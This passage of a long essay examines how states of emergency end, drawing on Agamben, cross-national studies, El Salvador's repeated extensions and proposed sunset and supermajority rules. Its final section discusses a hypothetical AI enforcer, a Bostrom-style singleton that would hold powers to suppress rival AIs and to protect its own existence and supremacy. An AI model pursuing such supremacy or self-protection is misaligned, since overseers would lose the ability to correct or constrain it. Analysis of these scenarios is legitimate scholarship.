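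The Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito, who also writes about politics and biological life, thought Italy's confused response looked more like a breakdown of public authority than a totalitarian takeover. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek argued that interpreting the measures as social control did not make the threat disappear.

In March Agamben changed his argument, saying that he was concerned with the political and ethical consequences of the measures, whatever the severity of the disease. Italians had given up work, friendships, religious services and even funerals, which he took as proof that their society believed in nothing except bare life. He also predicted that governments would try to continue their experiments after the health emergency, by keeping universities closed and teaching online, and by stopping people from meeting to discuss politics or culture. In 2021 he opposed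 Italy's "green pass", a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a negative test that people needed for many indoor activities and later for work.

By the end of March 2020, the epidemic had killed more than 12,000 people in Italy, which disproved the claim that it was an invention. The prediction about what would follow took longer to disprove. Italy's government extended its state of emergency several times but let it end on 31 March 2022, and it phased out most uses of the green pass that year. Universities reopened, and people went back to political meetings.

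Agamben's questions about proportionality were better than his forecast. It was reasonable to ask whether a government should ban funerals, and for how long. To answer, he would have needed to compare the harm of each measure with the number of deaths it might prevent, but in his theory the concern with survival was itself the problem. Nor did the theory provide a way to distinguish Italy, which gave up its pandemic powers, from Egypt, which used the pandemic to widen its emergency law.

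## What comparisons across countries show

Scholars chose Israel, Egypt and the other well-known cases because their emergencies lasted, so these cases can show how an emergency can become permanent but not how often this happens. Testing Agamben's claim that the exception has become the rule, or Higgs's claim that crises leave governments permanently stronger, requires data on emergencies in general, including the short ones that few people study.

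### Whether emergencies weaken democracy

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examines sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. It finds that democracies under a state of emergency were 75% more likely to undergo autocratization, defined as a decline in a regime's democratic attributes.

That figure is a relative risk. If a democracy had a hypothetical 4% chance of declining in an ordinary year, its chance under an emergency would be 7%, and 93 in 100 such years would still pass without a decline. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version with the same number of countries and the same period, put the increase at 59%. Both versions associate emergencies with a higher risk of decline, but the size of the increase evidently depends on how the researchers set up the analysis.

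The cause of the decline is harder to establish. An emergency may give a leader the means to weaken courts and opponents, or a leader who already plans to weaken them may declare an emergency to make that easier. A war or a wave of terrorism may also damage democracy and prompt the emergency. The 2019 paper compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a seriously ill democracy and may also make its condition worse.

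Hungary's emergency rule looks more like a symptom of democratic decline than a cause. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* described how, in March 2020, parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. But the Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid slide towards autocracy from 2010, so the pandemic emergency cannot have started it. In Türkiye, the emergency probably did more harm. Democracy was in trouble before the 2016 coup attempt, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used the emergency that followed to push through constitutional changes that gave the presidency lasting new powers.

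*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, compares three ways terrorism might undermine democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two cause most of the damage. If that is right, the crisis may matter more than the declaration. Some of the extra risk that Lührmann and Rooney found would come from the attacks and the politics around them, and a country would face that risk even if its government never declared an emergency.

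### What stronger emergency powers go with

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have collected the most data on emergency provisions in constitutions. According to their book *State of Emergency* (2024), at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. In the chapter *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, they count 171 countries with emergency provisions in their constitutions by 2013, about 90% of the total. Only seventeen countries have ever removed these provisions, and all but Austria later brought them back.

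To compare constitutions, Bjørnskov and Voigt score each one from 0 to 1 on six features and average the scores. Three features cover how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must approve it and what grounds justify it. The other three cover the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press. A higher score means fewer limits on the executive.

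The index does not include how an emergency ends, which the chapter covers separately. The share of constitutions that both limited emergencies to a set period and required the legislature to approve extensions rose from just under 19% in 1979 to about 36% in 2017. Constitutions also made emergencies easier to start between 1950 and 2017. The share of emergency provisions that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% to 81%, and the share that named disasters as a ground rose from about 7% to 38%.

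Stronger powers do not seem to save lives after natural disasters. In Bjørnskov and Voigt's detailed results, which cover up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, deaths were higher where the constitution gave the executive more powers, above all the power to suspend rights, whether or not the government had declared an emergency. On the legal site Verfassungsblog (2020), they made a broader claim than these results support, writing that governments that declared an emergency after a disaster saw more deaths than others, even allowing for the size of the disaster.

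Natural disasters make a better test than coups or terrorism because governments do not cause earthquakes. But a badly run state might write sweeping powers into its constitution and also lose more people to disasters because it neglects its building codes and hospitals. Bjørnskov and Voigt adjusted for income, type of government and other differences, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The results are stronger evidence against the claim that sweeping powers save lives than for the claim that they cause deaths.

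In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers or stayed past the constitutional time limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. A lawful emergency can still be permanent. Under Mubarak, Egypt's parliament repeatedly voted to extend the state of emergency, as the law required.

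*Returning to the Status Quo Ante* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on lasting harm. It measures how quickly countries regained their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly, others took a long time, and some may never have recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. These results do not fit a strict ratchet, in which countries never regain what they lose, but they support the worry that generous emergency powers are harder to give back.

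### How long emergencies last

Researchers have better data on whether countries declare emergencies than on how long they keep them. Datasets often record only whether a country declared an emergency in a given year, so a two-week curfew looks the same as ten months of detention without trial. Even counts of the countries that declared emergencies differ. For 1996 to 2004, one pair of researchers found 35 countries with at least one declaration, whereas Bjørnskov and Voigt found 49.

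*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found autocracies tend to have longer emergencies than democracies.

Average lengths can be misleading because a few very long emergencies account for most of the time countries spend under emergency rule. Suppose a country has ten emergencies, one after another, nine lasting a month each and one lasting thirty years. The median length is one month, but the thirty-year emergency accounts for 360 of the 369 months, or about 98% of the total.

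Most emergencies can therefore be short even if long ones account for most of the time people spend under emergency rule. This helps explain why lawyers who look at the emergencies now in force see permanent ones everywhere, while researchers who count declarations see mostly temporary measures. The median age of 7.8 years for American national emergencies covers only those still in force in June 2026, so it is little help in predicting how long a new emergency in another country will last.

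### How the Covid-19 emergencies ended

The pandemic is unusually useful for comparing countries because nearly every government faced the same danger at about the same time. At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency, and at least 125 declared one during the pandemic.

The American states provide the clearest record of how long these emergencies lasted. All fifty declared one in early 2020, and 25 still had emergency orders in force on 28 February 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022). The median was therefore about two years. Michigan's emergency was one of the shortest, as the state's supreme court ended it after about seven months. None remained by 22 May 2023, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *State Emergency Declarations* (2023).

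Most of these emergencies lapsed unless the governor renewed them. Governing, a magazine on state and local government, identified Washington and West Virginia as exceptions, where the governor had to act to end the emergency and had not yet done so. This is consistent with default rules mattering, though two states are not much evidence. Courts ended the emergencies in only two states, Michigan and Wisconsin. Seven governors, including those of New York and Virginia, ended their emergencies and later reinstated them, so a governor who ended one too early could evidently correct the mistake.

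Data for the rest of the world are less exact. When the World Health Organization ended its global emergency in May 2023, it noted that most countries had returned to pre-pandemic conditions, according to The Times of Israel's *COVID no longer a global emergency, WHO says, but pandemic not over*. This is a general description, not a count of legal declarations, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments seldom give up emergency powers. Edgell and colleagues found that 43 of 144 countries had emergency measures with no time limit in December 2020. Many of these countries probably ended them anyway once the disease became less dangerous.

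Some governments kept expanded emergency powers after the pandemic. Egypt's broader emergency law of May 2020 outlasted it. In Hungary, Orbán's government replaced its pandemic emergency in 2022 with one over the war in Ukraine so it could keep ruling by decree. Slovakia's law allowed an emergency of ninety days and one extension of forty, and during the second wave lawyers disputed whether the government could restart the count of days. According to Steuer (2023), in *States of Emergency, Simultaneous Overreach and Underreach and the COVID-19 Pan(dem)ic*, the government responded by having the law changed to create a "pandemic state of emergency", which it can extend indefinitely if parliament consents within twenty days of each decision. Slovakia ended its emergency in May 2021, but the law now limits future emergencies less strictly.

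V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that scores countries on democracy, tracked seven kinds of government abuse during the pandemic, including discrimination, police brutality, measures without an end date and restrictions on the media. It did not count a lockdown in itself as a violation. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) classified 144 countries by their worst quarter between March 2020 and June 2021. Thirteen had no violations, 30 had minor ones, 57 had moderate ones and 44 had major ones. Thirty of the 44 major violators were not democracies.

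Violations became less common over time. Between the second quarter of 2020 and the same quarter of 2021, the number of countries with major violations fell from 37 to 19, and the number with none doubled from 17 to 34. These figures may understate the decline, because for some questions about the media V-Dem's coders considered a country's general press freedom and not just its pandemic rules. A government that had censored newspapers for decades would keep a bad score whatever it did about the virus. However, the data end in June 2021, and many emergencies lasted at least another year.

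Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between the severity of violations in 2020 and reported deaths from Covid-19, after adjusting for health spending, age and other factors. Reported deaths are an imperfect measure because governments that restrict the press can also hide deaths. A check using excess deaths, which are harder to hide, gave a broadly similar result for the smaller group of countries with data.

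Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies. This does not necessarily contradict V-Dem's conclusion, because the two projects applied different tests. V-Dem compared governments' conduct with international standards, while Bjørnskov and Voigt asked whether governments had obeyed their own law. An autocrat whose constitution permits almost anything can abuse people lawfully. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that democratic governments follow the rules in a crisis. More permissive emergency provisions were also associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour, so giving a government more legal latitude does not seem to keep it within the law.

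The pandemic was also an easier case than most. Anyone could follow infections and deaths from week to week, and voters wanted their ordinary lives back. A terrorist or criminal threat has no such public measure, and the people who lose their liberty are usually a minority.

### El Salvador's popular emergency

El Salvador has been under a state of emergency (*régimen de excepción*) since 27 March 2022. The legislature approved it after gangs killed more than 80 people in a few days. The constitution limits each suspension of rights to thirty days but allows extensions. In November 2026 the legislature approved the 57th extension, which runs until 27 December, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026).

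The monthly vote has probably not been a strict control on El Salvador's emergency, which has survived all 57 votes. If each vote had carried even a 5% chance of failure, the emergency would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long. In October, 57 of the 60 legislators voted for the extension (News Millenium, *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima*, 2026). The previous extension passed by a shortened procedure (Parada, *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción*, 2026).

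El Salvador's courts do not obstruct the emergency either. During the pandemic, judges ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary arrests. Kolvani and colleagues record that he defied the rulings and in May 2021 orchestrated a purge of the judges involved. Bukele had therefore removed this check ten months before the emergency began, which fits the view that a declining democracy is more likely to declare a lasting emergency.

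The authorities had made more than 93,000 arrests under the emergency by September 2026, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). That is roughly one arrest for every 65 residents in a country of about six million people. The government itself has released thousands of detainees, and human rights groups have documented torture and several hundred deaths in custody.

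El Salvador's official homicide count fell from 6,656 in 2015 to 1,147 in 2021 and 114 in 2024. The count leaves out some deaths, such as those of people killed in clashes with the security forces, but far too few to explain the fall. More than four-fifths of the drop in yearly killings came before the emergency. The US Treasury attributed part of that earlier decline to a secret truce between Bukele's officials and the gangs, but the government denied there was one. Killings fell a further 90% during the emergency, and mass arrests broke the control that gangs had kept over many neighbourhoods during the earlier decline.

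Many Salvadorans feel freer as a result, because they can run a shop without paying extortion or cross a street that once marked a gang border. In February 2024 voters re-elected Bukele with about 85% of the vote, although the constitution had long barred consecutive terms. This complicates the usual account, in which leaders keep an emergency for fear of blame even though the public would be better off without it. Bukele does not need to hide the harm done by renewing the emergency, because most voters think the emergency is worth it.

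Salvadorans' support for the state of emergency is good evidence that it has brought benefits. It is weaker evidence that the arrests were justified, since the burden falls on detainees and their families, who are a minority. It also does not explain why the country still needs an emergency. With 57 of the 60 votes in the legislature, Bukele's supporters could write almost any policing power they wanted into ordinary law. They have already changed the law to allow mass trials of alleged gang members.

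The official reasons for renewal leave little room for an end to the emergency. The October decree was meant to preserve the security gains, and the September extension cited continuing gang-related conduct. This reasoning justifies another thirty days whether or not gangs have been active in the past month.

### What the end of a declaration can hide

Most declared emergencies end. Bjørnskov and colleagues studied 853 declarations. Even if a hundred of them had become permanent, far more than the literature describes, nearly nine in ten would have ended. Most Covid-19 emergencies also ended. Emergencies that last tend to occur in autocracies or weakening democracies, under governments that control the legislature, and in response to dangers with no obvious end, such as terrorism and crime.

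These figures are much less informative about emergency powers that governments moved into ordinary law. A dataset of declarations would record that France's state of emergency ended in 2017 and Egypt's in 2021, but not that both governments kept some of the powers.

Governments can also use exceptional powers without declaring an emergency. *This Time is Different* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that many governments used executive decrees during the pandemic as a substitute for a state of emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a similar practice in India, where the president, acting for the government, issued so many orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. If more governments do this, the number of declared emergencies could fall while the use of exceptional powers grows.

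Measuring civil liberties directly, as Bjørnskov and Voigt did for 850 emergencies, avoids part of this problem. But national scores are too coarse to reflect a power that affects few people. A researcher could conclude from them that French liberties had fully recovered even though dozens of people were still under the orders that replaced emergency house arrest.

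## Rules designed to force an end

Constitutions and statutes contain several kinds of rules for ending emergencies. The rules differ mainly in who must act to keep an emergency in force, and therefore in how many people a government must persuade or control.

| Rule | Who must act to continue the emergency | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit (Israel before 1992) | Nobody | It continues |
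| Expiry unless the executive renews (United States) | The president | It ends |
| Expiry unless the legislature approves (Israel today) | A majority of those voting | It ends |
| Rising majorities (South Africa) | A growing share of the legislature | It ends |
| Fixed maximum term (Poland) | Nobody can | It ends |

### Expiry dates and votes of approval

A sunset clause is weakest when the official who uses the powers can also renew them, as American presidents do by publishing a yearly notice. Johnson recommends sunset clauses but says they are no "silver bullet" without stronger legislative oversight and judicial review. Even an expiry date that only parliament can extend may lead to a permanent law, as it did in France in 2021.

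A vote of approval is most useful when the majority has changed or is divided. In March 2020 the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, declared an "epidemic situation of national scope", which gave the health ministry special powers. A year later it amended the law so that this status would lapse after three months unless the Bundestag voted to extend it, which it did in June and August 2021. After the September election, the parties forming the next government let the status expire in November, although infections had reached a record. They had just passed a law that moved some of the powers into ordinary law and kept milder measures available, but the rest ended without a vote to repeal them.

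Frequent renewal votes do little to end an emergency if the same majority always approves them. In El Salvador, each monthly renewal needs the support of two-thirds of all legislators, but Bukele's supporters hold far more seats than that.

### Fixed limits

The Roman dictatorship had a six-month limit that nobody could extend. Ackerman (2004) reports in *The Emergency Constitution* that about ninety dictators held the original office over three hundred years, and none exceeded the limit. Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, doubts the model would work today. Rome changed its consuls every year, whereas modern democracies choose experienced politicians to lead them and would be unlikely to replace one at the worst moment of a crisis.

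Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency for ninety days and a single extension of sixty. Ackerman objected that the emergency must then end regardless of conditions in the country, and that such a gap between law and reality invites lawlessness. In September 2021 the Polish government declared an emergency along the border with Belarus, which was steering migrants there, and kept journalists and aid workers out of the area. By the time the extension ran out, parliament had passed an ordinary law that let the interior minister close the same area, and the minister kept it closed for seven more months. The government thus kept the power it wanted most without breaking the constitutional limit. Egypt's government got around its own six-month limit by waiting three days and declaring a new emergency.

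### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman's proposed "supermajoritarian escalator" would make an emergency steadily harder to renew without ever forbidding renewal. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. In The American Prospect, Ackerman said he was not committed to these details.

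Ackerman designed the rule for terrorist attacks, which he thought could cause panic but could not destroy an established Western democracy. He therefore wanted emergency powers to reassure the public and prevent a second attack. The need for reassurance is greatest at the start, when almost any legislature would approve the powers. Later renewals need wider consent because six months of detention disrupts a person's life far more than a week does. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use the powers carefully.

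The escalator partly solves the problem of blame. Legislators who supported the first extensions can oppose a later one without seeming weak on terrorism, and just over a fifth of the legislature can end the emergency. In Ackerman's example, the emergency ends even though legislators vote 79 to 21 to renew it.

To help legislators judge whether the powers are still needed, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all government documents. The governing party would pick each chair from three opposition nominees. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would report publicly within a year.

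He also anticipated Egypt's three-day gap. When an emergency lapsed, declaring a new one would at first require the majority that the government had just failed to win, and this threshold would fall by one step every two months. A government with a bare majority could then declare an emergency for two or three months, wait two months and declare another. The country could be under emergency rule 50% to 60% of the time, compared with more than 98% under Egypt's cycle.

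The proposal has drawbacks. If a danger lasts, a fifth of the legislature could end powers that the country still needs, or demand unrelated concessions for its votes. Ackerman conceded that no legal design would protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent, and gave the Palestinian uprising of the time as an example. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected to what the emergency would permit while it lasted, above all the detention of people without the usual evidence against them, since a time limit does little to protect people from being wrongly detained in the first place.

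### Which votes count

A percentage rule has to specify whether the percentage is of votes cast or of all members. In December 2024 the Knesset renewed Israel's emergency by 29 votes to 7. If a 60% rule counted only votes cast, the renewal would have passed with 81%, enough even for Ackerman's final step. If the rule counted all 120 members, the government would have needed 72 votes and fallen 43 short.

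When the required majority is counted from all members, not just those present, an absence has the same effect as a vote against renewal, so a government has to bring its supporters to the chamber. Israel's government could probably have won 72 votes during a war, but its coalition had 68 seats at the time and would have needed at least four members from other parties.

When one party dominates, the size of the required majority matters more than the denominator. The 305 members who approved Mubarak's extension in 2008 made up 67% of Egypt's parliament, enough to meet a 60% requirement but not a 70% one. In El Salvador, 57 of 60 legislators (95%) voted for the October 2026 extension, enough to pass every step.

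### South Africa and Germany

South Africa's 1996 constitution contains what Ackerman called the first such escalator in the world. Under section 37, parliament can declare an emergency for up to 21 days, and a majority of the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months. Each later extension can also last up to three months but needs the votes of 60% of all members, or 240 of 400. Section 37 also lets the courts decide whether a declaration or extension is valid.

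Ackerman worried that a two-step rule was too weak for a country with a dominant party. The African National Congress had won 266 seats in 1999, enough to extend an emergency indefinitely by itself. It lost that ability in 2019, when it won 230 seats, and in 2024 it won 159, so the same rule now gives the other parties a veto.

When Covid-19 arrived, the South African government declared a state of disaster under a 2002 law instead of using section 37. That law lets a minister extend a state of disaster month by month without a vote in parliament, and the government kept this one in force for just over two years. This was better for citizens in one way, since a state of disaster does not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights. But a strict exit rule gives ministers a reason to look for a looser law, such as the 2002 one.

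Germany's Basic Law has four main types of emergency instead of a single all-purpose one. They cover an armed attack, a period of tension before one, an internal threat to the democratic order, and a natural disaster or grave accident. Each type allows different powers, so a government could not use powers meant for a war to respond to a flood.

The Bundestag can declare a "state of defence" for an armed attack only by two-thirds of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all its members. The second condition prevents a nearly empty chamber from making the decision. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, must also consent.

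The rules for ending a state of defence are weaker. It has no expiry date, and Ackerman criticised the Basic Law for letting it continue until both houses vote to end it. They must do so without delay once the conditions for it no longer exist, and the Bundesrat can force the Bundestag to consider the question, but neither provision sets a deadline. The rules for emergency legislation are better. If parliament cannot meet, a small joint committee may legislate in its place, but the committee's laws expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends. That leaves time to replace the useful ones, much like the six-month delay that the Association for Civil Rights in Israel requested in 2012. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so these rules have never been tested in practice.

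### Proposals to change American law

Under the main American proposal, an emergency would end, rather than continue, if Congress did nothing. The Brennan Center's *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power* (Weiser 2026) recommends that national emergencies expire after 30 days unless Congress approves them for a year, with a new vote for each further year. To keep an emergency in force, a president would need a majority in both chambers, not just 34 senators. The rule avoids the constitutional problem in *Chadha* because Congress would approve an emergency by passing an ordinary law, which the president would have good reason to sign.

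The leading bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), contains the 30-day limit and the yearly votes. It also requires Congress to approve the particular powers as well as the emergency, so Congress could strike out some powers and accept the rest. A president who later invoked another statute by order would need approval for that too. A president who failed to win approval could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term, though a successor could. Presidents might still dispute which circumstances are the same.

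Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* stresses the bill's fast procedures, which prevent a filibuster and let any member force a vote. Each chamber could still change its own procedures. The House did this in 2025 when it stopped counting calendar days, which blocked votes on ending the tariff emergencies and kept them in force. Under the bill, blocking a vote would instead end the emergency.

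The bill would change little for most current emergencies because it exempts those that use only IEEPA powers. An earlier version exempted all but three of the 34 emergencies then in force, according to *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019). In June 2026, all but five of the 51 emergencies rested on IEEPA. The bill would also cover IEEPA emergencies to which presidents had added other powers, such as the one over the drug trade. Steve Cohen, a Democrat who sponsors the bill with Republican Chip Roy, said in *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026) that an emergency from the Carter administration should not still be in effect. The only Carter emergency still in effect, declared over Iran in 1979, appears to be exempt.

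Without the exemption, yearly votes on 46 sanctions emergencies could take 460 hours of Senate debate, because the bill allows ten hours for each approval. Congress could make the exemption unnecessary by passing a permanent sanctions law with its own standards and appeals, so that freezing a militia leader's assets no longer required declaring an emergency.

Two other House bills from 2025 differ slightly. One, summarised in CongressDocket's *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025), has the same 30-day limit. The other, described in CongressDocket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025), requires congressional approval and sets a five-year maximum. The median age of existing emergencies in June was 7.8 years, so that maximum would end more than half of them if it applied to them. CongressDocket records no action on either bill after the House sent it to committees.

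In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with control starting in January. Later that month Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, urged Congress to use this opportunity to limit emergency powers, in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026). His argument draws on work with Joshua Braver, another law professor. In their chapter, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), they argue that many emergency powers are nearly unlimited and that presidents can use them at will. They call for both new legislation and judges who do not defer to the president.

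Somin and Braver would go further than the ARTICLE ONE Act. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that they want emergencies under the NEA to end unless Congress passes new legislation within 10 to 14 days, depending on whether it is in session. Somin would limit action under IEEPA to 30 or 60 days without an extension from Congress, and would let courts decide whether there was an "unusual and extraordinary threat". He would also reserve IEEPA sanctions for authoritarian states.

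A divided Congress might let a necessary state of emergency lapse. This is unlikely in a sudden crisis, since Congress authorised military force three days after the September 11 attacks. It is more likely a year later, when the danger is less visible and members can demand something for their votes. Involving judges raises a different problem, because courts have so often let the government decide whether an emergency exists. A statute requiring them to examine that question would make deference harder to justify, but could not give them better information or the confidence to overrule a president during a crisis.

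Reform has had support from both parties for years but has not become law. A Senate committee approved a version in 2019 by 12 votes to 2, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers*. In 2024 a House committee approved one unanimously and a Senate committee approved another by 13 to 1, the Niskanen Center reported. Cohen and Roy introduced the current bill on 20 August 2026, and the House referred it to three committees that day. FastDemocracy's *HR 10132* (2026) lists no later action. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If it passes, Trump could veto it. Congress might make him more likely to sign by delaying the new limits until the next president takes office.

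### Gross's alternative: break the law openly

All these rules assume that the law should authorise emergency powers and then limit them. Under Oren Gross's extra-legal measures model, officials instead break the law openly in a true emergency, and the public judges them afterwards. Voters might show approval by re-electing the officials, or legislators might do so by passing a law to protect them from lawsuits. Otherwise, the officials might be left to face prosecution and damages.

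The model needs no exit rule, because officials never gain a legal power that could outlast the crisis. To act again, they must break the law again and take the same risk. Gross wants to prevent judges from stretching the law under pressure and leaving a precedent for later governments. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), for instance, the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. President Ford formally rescinded the order authorizing the removal in 1976, and Congress compensated survivors in 1988, but the Court did not repudiate its decision until 2018.

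Abraham Lincoln came close to Gross's model at the start of the Civil War. He suspended habeas corpus in 1861 without asking Congress, then defended the decision to Congress afterwards. In 1863 Congress passed a law authorising suspension and protecting officials from lawsuits. However, Lincoln maintained that he had acted lawfully, and Congress gave its approval during the war, when it could hardly judge him calmly.

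Ackerman objected that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue could stir up public fear and establish permanent arbitrary rule. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) criticised the general idea of protecting a constitution by abandoning it in emergencies. Frightened voters may also approve almost anything done to an unpopular minority, and each approval leads later officials to expect the same.

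Gross's model suits a single desperate act better than a long-running programme. An official might break into a building to stop a bomb and explain it the next day, but a ministry that detained thousands of people for years would need laws, budgets and cooperative courts. Honest officials might therefore find it hard to run a permanent emergency under this model, but it includes no way to force dishonest officials to confess.

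### When a danger never ends

Alan Greene, a legal scholar, takes almost the opposite approach in *Permanent States of Emergency and the Rule of Law* (2018). He argues that states should use emergency powers only against exceptional, temporary dangers. If a threat has no foreseeable end, they should respond with ordinary law and the full protection of rights. Weiser similarly argues that an American emergency lasting for generations is "by definition, not an emergency" but a problem for ordinary lawmaking.

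Greene would keep emergency powers. In 2020 he argued that European states should formally derogate from the European Convention on Human Rights over Covid-19, so that exceptional restrictions stayed separate from the normal law of rights. If courts instead accepted a lockdown as an ordinary limit on liberty, later governments could cite those rulings in normal times.

The definition is useful because a government could no longer renew an emergency just by showing that terrorists still exist. Their continued existence would be a reason to use ordinary law. But the definition doesn't include a test for when a long crisis becomes a permanent one. Ukraine's war has lasted almost five years, and its government cannot be expected to manage an invasion under peacetime rules. Somebody has to decide that a danger has become permanent, and courts have been reluctant to do so.

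Greene's approach would also leave some dangerous people free who could have been detained under emergency powers. Ordinary criminal law requires evidence that prosecutors can use in open court, but intelligence agencies sometimes have strong suspicions without such evidence. Britain accepted a version of this risk when it released the Belmarsh detainees in 2005, though it restricted their movements.

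Rules that force an emergency to end could also reduce liberty. A government that cannot use emergency powers will ask parliament to put them into ordinary law, where they may have no expiry date. Greene's condition that ordinary law keep its full safeguards is meant to prevent this. France's 2017 law only partly met that condition, because it required a judge's approval for searches but not for restrictions on movement.

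### Which rules can survive a determined government

Requiring the legislature to approve an emergency is enough to stop a president who lacks a majority there. Such a rule would have ended Trump's border wall emergency in 2019 and, if it covered the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 2025 emergency over Canada, which the Senate opposed.

A government with a modest majority can win those renewal votes. To prevent this, the rules must require a supermajority of all members for renewal and limit declaring the emergency again. But in most countries, the same government can pass the powers it wants as an ordinary law with a simple majority. If renewal requires 70% of the votes and a permanent statute requires 51%, the escalator may lead the government to choose the statute. The escalator works only where the constitution protects rights against ordinary legislation and courts enforce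 that protection.

No voting rule will stop a government that controls nearly the whole legislature and has removed the judges who resisted it, as in El Salvador. But rules written earlier can make it harder for a government to gain that much power, for example by keeping elections on schedule and protecting judges from dismissal during an emergency.

Legislators can also replace emergency powers with ordinary statutes, so that a government loses less when an emergency ends. Israel did this with its emergency shipping regulations, and Congress could do the same with sanctions. Such statutes need proper safeguards of their own, but they give ministries fewer reasons to ask for another renewal.

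## Why the threat of a rival AI would have no clear end

Ordinary law can take over from emergency powers once a danger has passed or become familiar. Some dangers might do neither, as in the extreme hypothetical case of an AI enforcer. This AI system would have a mandate to uphold a minimal framework of rules among people with different values, such as bans on violence and weapons of mass destruction. It would normally enforce only those rules, but if the framework's survival were at stake, it would gain wider powers, as a government does in a state of emergency. The most serious threat would be a rival AI, another system, existing or possible, that could defeat the enforcer or destroy the framework.

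Nobody has built such an enforcer. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. An AI enforcer would be a singleton with a narrow mandate. It could stop rivals, and its duty to protect the framework would give it a standing reason to do so.

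Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* explained why people might want such an agency. The hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless societies became much better at policing individuals and at cooperating globally. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, repeats one of Bostrom's examples, in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Defeating an enemy would not end that danger, because the recipe would remain. Bostrom concluded, in a passage reproduced in the online discussion *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, that humanity stays vulnerable until it closes the gaps in both policing and global cooperation. He took this as a reason to build a permanent capacity for stronger surveillance, though one that other reasons might outweigh.

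### How a rival AI differs from a human enemy

Wars usually end when one side surrenders or both make peace. Terrorist campaigns sometimes end in a similar way, as when the Islamic Group's leaders called a ceasefire in Egypt in 1997. A ceasefire works if somebody can speak for most of the people who would otherwise fight, but nobody could do that for everyone able to build a powerful AI, including people who have not yet started building one.

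Stopping one AI project would also leave other developers able to catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) is likely to cause human extinction.

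An AI project is easy to notice only while it needs a large data centre. The finished model is a file that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run, so seizing one copy does not remove the others. Scher and colleagues accept that even a worldwide halt could not stop people from using models whose developers have already released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Quiet years would be less reassuring than they are with terrorism. In the earlier example, a threat was either live or gone, and each quiet year made it more likely to have gone. But a new rival project could begin in any year. Suppose that a live threat stays quiet in a share *q* of years under emergency powers, and that a new threat appears in a share *a* of the years when none is live. If *a* is smaller than 1 − *q*, the probability of a live threat at the start of a year eventually settles at

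*a* / (1 − *q*).

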